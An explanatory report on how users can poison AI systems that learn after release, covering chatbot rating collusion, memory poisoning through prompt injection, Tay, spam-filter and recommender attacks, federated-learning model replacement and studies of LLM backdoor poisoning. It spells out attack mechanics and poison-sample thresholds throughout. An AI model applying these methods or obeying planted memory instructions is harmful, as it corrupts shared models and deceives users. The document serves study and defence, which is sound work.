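# How users can maliciously change AI systems that keep learning after release

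## How do deployed models keep changing, and who can steer the changes?

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from examples instead of hand-written rules. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines what the model puts out for a given input. Training is the process that sets them. The basic way to train a language model, the kind behind a chatbot, is to have it predict the next word of a sentence and then adjust the weights slightly so that the right word becomes more likely. The predictions are close to random at first and improve over millions of sentences. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model keeps no copies of those sentences, only the adjusted weights. So nobody can delete one bad lesson from a trained model the way they would delete a file.

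Many products no longer fit the textbook division between training and deployment, the stage at which people use the model for real. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses that division to sort attacks by the stage they target. The providers of these products collect data from use, train the model on it and release the result to the same users, who then produce more data. This cycle is an update loop. Other products change without training, because the assistant stores notes about its user and reads them again later. In both cases, people gain some influence over how the system will behave later just by using it, and some people use that influence in bad faith. In 2016, users drove Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse within a day of its release.

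### One turn of the update loop

A user's rating of a chatbot's answer, such as a thumbs-up, can change the model only if the provider logs it, and submitting a rating can undo the user's choice to opt out of training. ChatGPT users can tell OpenAI not to train on their conversations, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may still train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer in it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a similar clause. Users who turn off the Keep Activity setting keep their future chats out of training, but if they submit feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context and may use both the feedback and the chats to improve its models.

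According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years and removes its link to the user's ID before using it. This protects privacy, but people who later inspect the training data may not be able to tell that, for example, forty ratings came from one account, unless the company checks for this beforehand.

The provider then has to turn behaviour into a training signal, meaning a number or a comparison that a training program can use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives an example from Cursor, a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. An accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p*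 − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training for a higher reward therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real formula is more complicated and also takes account of the suggestion's size. But its only evidence of whether a suggestion was good is what the programmer did, so someone who accepts bad code, in haste or on purpose, sends the same signal as someone who accepts good code.

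Chatbot providers can use ratings more directly through preference tuning, a form of training that makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. One learns from single responses rated thumbs up or down, and the other learns from pairs in which one response was preferred. Both compare the model with an earlier reference copy of itself. For this step, Google also has human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for the models to learn from.

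The provider then fine-tunes the existing model instead of training a new one. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The provider can adjust all the weights, or leave them fixed and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. A careful provider releases the new version only if it passes a set of tests, called a release gate. It also keeps the old version so that it can go back after a bad update, which is called a rollback. After release, the provider starts the next round of logging, now with the changed model's answers.

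The length of an update cycle varies widely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in September 2025 that most language model providers released a new model only every few months, but Cursor has since reported a cycle of about five hours for its coding agent.

An ordinary user can influence this process in two ways, by writing prompts and by reacting to the answers. The model writes the answers, and the provider does everything afterwards. Security researchers have usually assumed that an attacker has much more control than this. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe in *AI Integrity* that companies draw most of the data for this late phase of training from private sources, so tampering with it generally takes an insider, but they name user feedback as an exception.

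### The channels of change

Retraining by the provider is one of several ways a deployed system changes. These ways differ most in how far a change reaches: one session, one account, one customer's copy, or all users.

| Channel | What changes | Reach | How fast | What an ordinary user controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider retraining on user data | Weights of the shared model | All users | Usually months; hours in a few products | Prompts, ratings and other reactions; whether the provider may train on their chats |
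| Customer fine-tuning | Weights of one customer's copy, or an adapter | That copy and everyone it serves | Once the training job ends and the customer switches over | As the customer: the training examples. As a user of the customer's product: nothing, unless the customer trains on usage |
| Persistent memory | Stored text; the weights stay the same | Normally one account | From the next conversation, sometimes sooner | What to save or delete; whether memory is on; which links and files the assistant opens |
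| Test-time learning | Weights, or some of them, while the model is in use | One session, or more if the system keeps the changes | Within the conversation | The inputs |
| Training on users' devices | Weights on the device and, through combined updates, the shared model | All participants | After each round of combining | The data on the device; with technical skill, the update itself |

Test-time learning, in which a model updates its weights on the inputs it is processing, remains largely experimental. Training on devices usually takes the form of federated learning, in which each phone or computer trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which merges them into one shared model. Chatbot users can't send these updates directly, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that a participant in federated learning can skip the data and send a malicious one.

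Persistent memory is text that an assistant stores and reads again in later conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), such memories typically hold style and format preferences, details of past projects, and standing instructions such as a request to cite sources. Most assistants with this feature let users view and delete the entries, but nobody can view a model's weights in an equivalent way.

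The privacy settings in the last column let people keep their own chats out of training, but don't stop other people's ratings from changing the model they use. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and neither does Anthropic, except for feedback that the customer chooses to send. But if a provider serves the same model to consumers and companies, consumer feedback still affects the model a company uses, even if that company shares nothing. OpenAI also lets organisations volunteer their feedback, fine-tuning data and API traffic for future training, so material meant for one customer's copy could also influence the shared model.

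### What an attacker may want

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model worse or slower at everything. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and think it is fairly easy to notice, since routine performance tests detect it. They contrast it with subversion, where the model keeps its abilities but serves the attacker.

Steering a model on one subject is a mild form of subversion. The model might praise one government or repeat one false claim about a medicine and answer everything else as before. Banerjee and Aarne expect evaluators to catch a broad political slant by asking about politics many times. Evaluators are less likely to catch a slant on a narrower subject, because they have no particular reason to ask about one small company or an obscure drug.

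A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or signs that a piece of code belongs to a certain organisation. The model behaves normally in tests that lack the trigger, which makes the backdoor hard to detect, but it also means the backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears in the input. Searching the training data for the trigger may not help either. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples that contained neither.

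Other attackers aim to remove a model's safeguards. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, and a customer with access to fine-tuning can try to train those refusals away. The attacker is often the system's own user, who wants an unrestricted copy, and the people at risk are outsiders who may never use it.

Finally, some companies try to steer AI assistants to promote themselves. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of likely attackers because they judge that the profits would not justify the technical effort. In the same year, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to plant recommendations for themselves in the memory of people's assistants. These findings are compatible because Banerjee and Aarne are considering the weights of the most advanced models, which are hard to access. Planting a memory entry takes much less effort, and Microsoft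 found free tools that reduce the job to installing a website plugin.

### Three cases

Poisoning means supplying data so that a system which learns from it or stores it behaves as the attacker wants. It can be confused with jailbreaking and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions within one conversation, with nothing retained afterwards. In a prompt injection, the model reads material such as a web page or an email and follows instructions hidden there as if its user had given them. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, with no reliable mark to tell them apart. One incident can involve both poisoning and prompt injection if the attacker uses hidden instructions to cause a lasting change in the system.

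When a user talks a chatbot into writing something it should have refused, this is a jailbreak only as long as nothing carries over from the conversation. The weights stay the same, and the next user gets an unchanged system. But if the user gives the forbidden answer a thumbs up, the whole conversation may enter the provider's training data, and a user who does this deliberately and repeatedly is attempting to poison the model. The same applies to a conversation that leaves an instruction in the assistant's memory.

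A shop can put a button on its website that offers an AI summary of the page. The button's link opens the customer's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the shop as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the shop has used prompt injection to poison its memory, and the assistant will later treat the entry as the customer's own preference. The attack affects only that customer's account and doesn't change the model's weights. Microsoft classes it as prompt injection, although it fits the definition awkwardly because the instruction arrives in the box where the customer would normally type and so looks like the customer's own words. Microsoft's researchers counted attempts rather than successes, and found that success varied between assistants and over time.

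The third case is a group that rates false answers highly. Its members ask questions that sometimes draw out a false claim and give the answer a high rating when the claim appears, without breaking any restriction or hiding any instructions. The ratings don't change the model immediately, but if the provider trains on them and the release gate misses the effect, every user receives the altered model at the next update. Hillel and colleagues showed that this mechanism can work. In their experiments, a few hundred such interactions were enough to plant false claims in a model with 7 billion weights. However, they simulated the feedback and did not attack a live product. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted. A high rate in the laboratory doesn't show how much of the poisoned data a company's filters would let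 through. One person can also act as the group by running many accounts that look like independent users, which security researchers call Sybil accounts.

### Malicious change and honest feedback

Feedback can damage a model even without an attacker. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how this happened to Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Training on ordinary use therefore taught Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. The developers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

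If a group of users had set out to make Composer timid, the data might have looked much the same. Hillel and colleagues write each logged interaction as a triple (*x*, *y*, *f*), for the prompt, the response and the rating. The user chooses *x* and *f*, and the model generates *y*. The triple doesn't include the user's motive. A user who believes a false claim and approves of an answer repeating it leaves the same triple as a user who knows the claim is false. Searching for foreign text doesn't help much either, because the model wrote the response. Hillel and colleagues call such feedback "malicious but protocol-compliant".

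Any evidence of malicious intent comes mostly from patterns across many records, such as accounts created in the same week, near-identical prompts, or a burst of ratings on a subject that few people normally ask about. Each pattern can also have an innocent cause, because a rumour in the news, a school assignment or a fan forum can lead many people to ask the same question and express the same opinion. A provider that discards every such cluster will lose honest feedback, some of it from the people who know the subject best.

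A false answer needs correcting whoever taught it, so motive may hardly matter for the repair itself. It matters more after the repair. Composer's users did not change their behaviour to get round the new reward, but an attacker who notices that a filter has removed last month's ratings can try different prompts or new accounts.

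## What happened to earlier systems that learned from their users?

Spam filters faced adaptive attackers long before chatbots did. Email providers retrain these filters regularly because spam keeps changing, so spammers supply part of the training data. Recommender systems, a Twitter chatbot and the software that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard have also learned from unvetted users. Researchers have measured how much an attacker could change some of these systems, but for others the public record shows only that people tried.

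### Spam filters

SpamBayes, a free filter downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, scored each word by counting how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones ("ham") had contained it. If the training mail held equal amounts of both, the raw score was the share of messages containing the word that were spam, so a word seen in 90 spam messages and 10 ham messages scored 0.9. SpamBayes combined the most informative scores in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it treated anything up to 0.15 as ham and anything above 0.9 as spam, and marked the rest "unsure".

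*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how an outsider could use this scoring to make people lose real mail, without mislabelling anything. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The recipient's organisation correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter on them. Those words then score higher, so genuine messages containing them start to look like spam.

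Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a filter trained on 10,000 messages from a public collection of emails. Adding 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. Those emails contained 90,000 words common in Usenet discussion groups. Attack emails based on a standard English dictionary did less harm because they lacked the slang and misspellings of real correspondence. The researchers acknowledge that the 1% figure understates how much text the attack used, because the emails were enormous. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original training mail.

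A more selective version of the attack targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words likely to appear in the bid and sends spam containing them. When the attacker guessed half of the words and sent 100 emails to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. In another test, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. That test is harder to interpret because it used only 20 target messages and the attack's size is reported inconsistently. The paper gives it as both 300 emails and 16% of the original mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. Nelson and colleagues also measured each email's effect on the filter before training on it, which detected the dictionary emails but not the selective ones.

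These were simulations that assumed the organisation trains on whatever arrives without inspecting it. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described real attacks in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). He wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and he counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the attackers in the SpamBayes experiments, these spammers controlled the labels, which should have made their job easier.

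Bursztein doesn't say how far the filter moved or how much extra spam reached people's inboxes, so his account establishes that organised groups tried to skew it but gives little evidence of whether they succeeded. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one part would not necessarily have let the spam through. His count is probably a minimum, because a small, slow campaign would look much like ordinary disagreement about what counts as spam.

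### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter. According to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020), Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets when Microsoft's team decided to take it down after 16 hours. Some of those tweets denied the Holocaust or insulted a well-known game developer. On 30 March the team accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and it flooded its followers with a message telling them they were too fast and should rest.

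Microsoft's explanation for Tay's inappropriate responses changed over the first few days. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the company's Thursday statement: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which doesn't imply any learning. On Friday, Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016). He blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". PCWorld pointed out that he did not explain how the attack worked.

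*Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) reported that some of the offensive tweets came from Tay's function for repeating a user's words on request, while others were "organic". The repeated tweets are not evidence of learning, since the user wrote them and Tay only copied them. If nothing carried over to later conversations, this was not poisoning either.

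Sources disagree about how Tay came to write those other tweets. PCWorld wrote that "many believe" Tay also absorbed the phrases it repeated and used them later. Rivas and colleagues present the same idea as fact, but their account rests on press reports. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, claims that Tay began by parroting abuse and soon produced it unprompted, but gives no evidence for that sequence. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, rejected the word "learning". In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he described Tay as recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words, and hoped for an explanation of where each tweet had come from.

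Hammond's objection is partly about terminology. If Tay stored one person's insults and repeated them to someone else, that would count as poisoning, however crude the software was. But an offensive reply that no one dictated doesn't prove that this happened, because Tay's developers had also drawn on public data, which can contain abuse, and a chatbot may match the tone of the message it is answering. Settling the matter would require tracing the tweets through Microsoft's logs, or comparing Tay's answers to the same harmless questions before and after the abuse. None of these accounts includes either check, so the public doesn't know what share of the abusive tweets were copies made on request, or whether one user's messages changed what Tay told another.

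The role of filtering is also unclear. Ingram wrote that Microsoft apparently had no automated filters for specific terms such as racist labels, while Lee said that his team had built in "a lot of filtering" and had stress-tested the bot. Both could be right if the filters covered other problems. Tay is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot within hours of its release, but weak evidence about how easily users can retrain one.

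### Recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or restaurants a website suggests, and some of them learn from users' ratings. People rate only a small part of any catalogue, so the system predicts the missing ratings from the ones it has. An attacker can register many fake accounts, give each one plausible ratings for a chosen set of items, and add a high rating for the product they want to promote. The system may then predict that real people whose ratings resemble those of the fake accounts will like the product too. Researchers call this profile injection, or shilling.

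Other recommenders learn from browsing, so the attacker doesn't have to rate anything. Two videos count as co-visited when someone watches one after the other in the same browser session. For each pair, YouTube's published method divided the number of co-visits by the product of the two videos' total views. This keeps very popular videos from appearing beside everything else, but it also lets a little-watched video rank highly with relatively few co-visits, which a script can generate.

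Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tested such attacks on live websites. On each site they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to push out of recommendation lists, then ran their script for three weeks from a single server. On YouTube, each promoted video ended up in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, which together had over 600,000 views. Those views were earlier traffic to the pages, so they don't show how many people noticed or clicked the planted recommendation. The researchers avoided videos with more than a million views because influencing their lists would have taken more computing power or time than they had.

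The attack worked less well on eBay. The site strongly favoured visits by registered users, so the researchers had to create accounts. It also didn't show how often people had viewed each item, so the researchers had to guess how many fake visits they needed, and they wasted some effort on lists that never changed. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 other restaurants on average, but some entries never moved, and the researchers suspected that businesses had paid for those places. On LinkedIn, a promoted profile appeared in about 15 more lists.

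Their statistics for Amazon cover only products that had sold no more than a handful of times. Once a product sold more than that, Amazon replaced its list of co-viewed items with one based on purchases. The researchers did not attack any purchase-based list, because faking a purchase means paying for it. The cost of faking a signal can therefore protect a system even if its learning method is simple.

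To push an item out of a list, an attacker had to lift several other items above it, which took more fake visits than getting an item in. It is therefore harder for a business to hide a rival than to promote itself.

In this experiment, unlike the Gmail and Tay cases, outside researchers measured what an attack did to commercial systems. Real visitors could have seen the altered recommendations, so the researchers kept the experiment small and reported the weakness to the companies. The results are nearly ten years old and don't show how well the same attack would work today. Many newer recommenders use neural networks, and researchers have designed fake-rating attacks for those too.

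### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model on users' own devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The server then adds the average of these updates to the shared model. Google has used this method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri.

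If an attacker trains a backdoored model on one device and returns the ordinary update, the backdoor fails because averaging cancels most of the update and the shared model soon forgets the rest. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) got round this by enlarging the update. If the server averages 100 updates of equal weight, the attacker multiplies the malicious one by 100, and averaging brings it back to its original size. The general factor is *n*/*η*, where *n* is the number of participants and *η* is the learning rate that the server applies to the combined updates. Near the end of training, the honest updates are small and largely cancel out, so the shared model becomes almost a copy of the attacker's. This method, which the paper calls model replacement, can plant a backdoor in a single round, and smaller multipliers also worked well.

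A server that examines updates can easily spot one many times the usual size. A simple defence called norm-bounding shrinks every update that exceeds a set size. But the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes versions of the attack that evade such checks by keeping updates within a normal range, and others that use a distributed backdoor to exploit the system's decentralised design. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the combined update. This protects users' privacy but prevents the server from inspecting individual updates.

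Researchers disagree about whether any of this threatens a real product. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that earlier studies gave attackers implausible resources. Some studies assumed that the attacker controlled 25% of participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so this would mean 250 million phones. The team tested much smaller shares against plain averaging, with no defence added. Two of its four members worked at Google. The table gives the accuracy of the shared model on three standard tests.

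| Test | No attack | False training data on 0.1% of devices | Manipulated updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. Their results support this for false training data, but less convincingly for manipulated updates, which reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase when the attacker controlled only one device in 10,000. For Gboard, however, that share would be around 100,000 phones. Defences helped considerably. With an aggregation rule built to resist poisoning, attackers who controlled 1% of devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and norm-bounding protected the model about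 as well as more elaborate methods.

The low figures for defended systems apply only where companies use such defences. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that plain averaging was the only rule real applications had adopted. Five years later, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine industry software platforms and listed a defence against poisoning for only two.

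*Back to the Drawing Board* also doesn't answer Bagdasaryan and colleagues directly. It measures attacks that make the model worse at everything, but a backdoored model may show no such loss of accuracy.

A preprint by Chen and colleagues tests six backdoor attacks alongside attacks on general accuracy. The attacker controls between 1% and 10% of devices, the server picks participants at random, and the devices differ in their data, speed and connection quality. Attack results varied much more between datasets and from round to round than in idealised tests. Several attacks that had looked strong in those tests either stopped working or visibly damaged the model's normal performance. The researchers recommend averaging the attack success rate over the last tenth of the training rounds, because a backdoor that works in the final round may have failed in the one before.

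Random selection is a large part of their argument. If the server picks 10% of devices in each round, the chance that it picks a particular device five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. This is a serious obstacle for attacks that need several consecutive rounds, but much less of one for model replacement, which needs only one round. Chen and colleagues separately object that enlarging the update, as model replacement does, hurts the model's normal accuracy enough to give the attacker away. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also treats model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, because it assumes a stronger attacker.

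The sceptics have the better case on broad sabotage, provided that the server at least limits the size of updates (norm-bounding). The question is still open for backdoors. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 devices, so their attackers controlled a much larger share than anyone could plausibly control in a product with a billion users. They also added no defence against poisoning, whereas a careful company would. A more decisive experiment would test hard-to-notice backdoors from perhaps one device in 10,000, in a large population, against a server that uses norm-bounding.

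### What carries over to language models

These attackers used the channels through which the systems normally learned, so none of them had to break into a company's servers. A small number of contributions could also have a disproportionate effect. The SpamBayes attack emails were 1% of the messages but contained most of the words, and a single device in federated learning could multiply its own update. A provider that only checks what share of its training data comes from each user could miss both attacks.

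Damage is harder to find in a language model than in these earlier systems. The owner of a SpamBayes filter could look up which words had gained a higher score, and anyone could see which videos YouTube listed beside a given video. A language model has no comparable list to check, so its provider has to find a planted claim by asking a question that leads the model to repeat it.

Users of a chatbot that learns from ratings also have less control over the training material. They rate answers the chatbot wrote, whereas a spammer writes the whole email and someone using Tay's repeat function wrote the whole tweet. The model-replacement attack is the least applicable because it requires sending updates to the weights, which chatbot users cannot do.

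Frequent updates also help attackers. The websites in the co-visitation experiment updated their recommendations within 24 to 48 hours, and the researchers' script checked its progress every 12 hours and chose new pages where it had failed. Someone who tries to poison a chatbot that its provider updates every few months gets no such feedback, and the provider has time to test the new model before releasing it. Products with short update cycles, such as Cursor's coding agent, lose much of this protection because an attacker could see the effect of one attempt within hours and adjust the next.

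## How can a few users outweigh many?

A few hundred dishonest users can sway a system trained on millions of ratings when few honest users rate the subject under attack. Even a huge dataset may not prevent this if it contains no honest example that contradicts what the attackers teach. In a simple average of everyone's scores, the honest users would outweigh the attackers.

### Averages and medians

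Suppose a system averages scores that run from 0 to 1. If 1% of the scores are false, they can move the average by at most 0.01, because no two scores can differ by more than 1. But if people can report any number, such as how many minutes they waited for a delivery, a single report can move the average by any amount. When 999 people report 10 minutes and one reports a million, the average is about 1,010. Model replacement in federated learning exploits the same lack of a limit, since the attacker enlarges one device's update enough that it still takes effect after averaging.

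The median is the middle value when the reports are sorted, so it doesn't matter how extreme a false report is. If a share *ε* of the reports is false and all the false ones are too high, the median moves to the point 0.5/(1 − *ε*) of the way through the honest reports. The table shows how far false reports can move each measure.

| False share of all reports | Average of scores from 0 to 1 | Average of unlimited numbers | Median |
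|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Up to 0.01 | Any distance | To the honest reports' 50.5th percentile |
| 10% | Up to 0.10 | Any distance | To the 55.6th percentile |
| 25% | Up to 0.25 | Any distance | To the 66.7th percentile |
| 50% | Up to 0.50 | Any distance | Any distance |

A small shift in percentile can still change the value a lot if honest opinion is divided. If 51 people give a product one star and 49 give it five, the median is one star. Adding three false five-star ratings raises the median to five stars, but raises the average only from 2.96 to 3.02.

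### A rare topic

Suppose a provider collects 1,000,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings before an update, and 100 of them concern a false claim that the model sometimes makes about an obscure medicine. Ten of these honest ratings approve of the claim and 90 reject it. An attacker then adds 300 approvals.

The attacker supplied about 0.03% of all ratings. If 80% of the honest ratings across all subjects were positive, the overall approval rate rises to 80.006%, a change nobody would notice. But the attacker supplied 300 of the 400 ratings about the medicine, or 75%, which raises approval of the false claim from 10% to 77.5%. Taking the median wouldn't help, because most ratings on this subject are now false. Even 81 false approvals would have been enough to give the claim majority approval, unless the provider capped how much each account counts.

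The same 300 approvals would have raised approval only from 10% to about 10.3% on a subject with 100,000 honest ratings divided in the same way. Attackers would have needed more than 80,000 approvals to reach a majority. Protection therefore depends much more on how many honest people rate that particular subject than on the size of the whole dataset.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general form of this idea. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs *n* clean examples to answer a particular question correctly. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, up to a constant factor. In the medicine example, one honest rating in 10,000 concerns the claim. If a learner needed five such ratings, it would need about 50,000 ratings in all, so the limit would be about 1,000,000/50,000, or 20 poisoned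 ratings. That figure is very rough because the constant factor is unknown. The conjecture applies to each question separately, so a dataset that is robust on common questions can still be fragile on rare ones.

### How examples push on the weights

Every example a language model learns from adjusts the same weights, whatever its subject. Each adjustment, called a gradient update, goes in the direction that reduces the error, and a setting called the learning rate controls its size.

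A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a few users can outweigh many. It predicts a rating between −1 (disapproval) and 1 (approval) as *ax* + *by*, where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 for ordinary questions, and *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 for questions about the medicine. The error is the actual rating minus the predicted one. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update adds 0.01 × error × *x* to *a* and 0.01 × error × *y* to *b*.

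Before the attack, *b* is −0.8, which matches the honest ratings on the medicine. The attacker's first approval has an error of 1.8, so it raises *b* by 0.018. Later approvals also raise *b*, while most of the 100 honest ratings on the medicine lower it. If the approvals and honest ratings are evenly mixed, *b* is about 0.53 after all 400 ratings on the medicine. The other 999,900 honest ratings have *y* = 0, so they don't change *b*.

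In a real model, subjects overlap. Suppose *y* is 0.01 for ordinary questions instead of 0, so each ordinary update moves *b* a hundredth as much as it moves *a*. The attack raised *b* by 1.33, which raises predictions on ordinary questions by 0.0133. Honest ratings correct that error almost entirely by lowering *a*, and *b* falls by only about 0.00013. Once the ordinary predictions are right again, those ratings stop changing *b*.

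A backdoor separates poisoned examples from clean ones even more sharply, because the attacker can choose a trigger that no honest user ever writes. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines a backdoor attack so that it must work however many clean examples the learner also sees, and shows that such attacks exist for a natural family of functions. One condition is that some model of the type being trained can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly.

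In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate exactly what it takes to plant a backdoor in a single artificial neuron. An attacker who poisons less of the data needs a stronger trigger, meaning one that changes the input more. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong if the neuron can only reweight fixed features of its input, but only about three times as strong if it can learn a new feature that responds to the trigger. In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so it is tiny when that share is small. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples still works as a dataset grows.

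### Count or share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by poisoning pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Counting repeats and extra runs with more or less text, they trained 72 models.

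Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever it encountered the phrase. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so training on more than 20 times as much clean text gave no visible protection.

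Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

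The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the training method and the behaviour. In the GPT-3.5 tests, lowering the learning rate raised the number from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an AI agent secretly call a software tool, reports a much higher threshold. In 161 fine-tuning runs, no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The GPT-3.5 result is stronger evidence that adding clean data does not dilute the poison, because the largest clean dataset in *SilentCall* was only four times the size of the smallest.

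Later training can also undo the effects of poisoning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with enough clean examples, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5, 100 examples that taught the opposite behaviour brought the rate below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not show that a pretraining backdoor survives the full training of a commercial chatbot. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

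*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors through three stages of training after pretraining. When 0.01% or less of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage. Each setting had only one training run, but the result is a good reason not to assume that 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a finished product.

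Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

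This relies on an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy's output even though that output doesn't visibly contain it. But diluting the malicious data with other data also helped the attack without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 answers that gave obsolete bird names to a user called Michael. About 8% of its later answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 answers to other users that used current bird names raised this to 72%.

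The proposed explanation is close to the two-weight model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can link the trait to either, and it mostly links it to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which makes the name the better predictor of the trait. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect. A provider that tests suspicious data by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears only when that data is mixed with clean examples.

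### From documents to ratings

None of these experiments used ratings. The attackers in the Souly study wrote the gibberish they wanted the model to produce, whereas a chatbot user can only reward answers the model already gives sometimes. Honest users also never use the attacker's secret trigger, but some of them rate claims about a real medicine, and those ratings counteract the attacker's.

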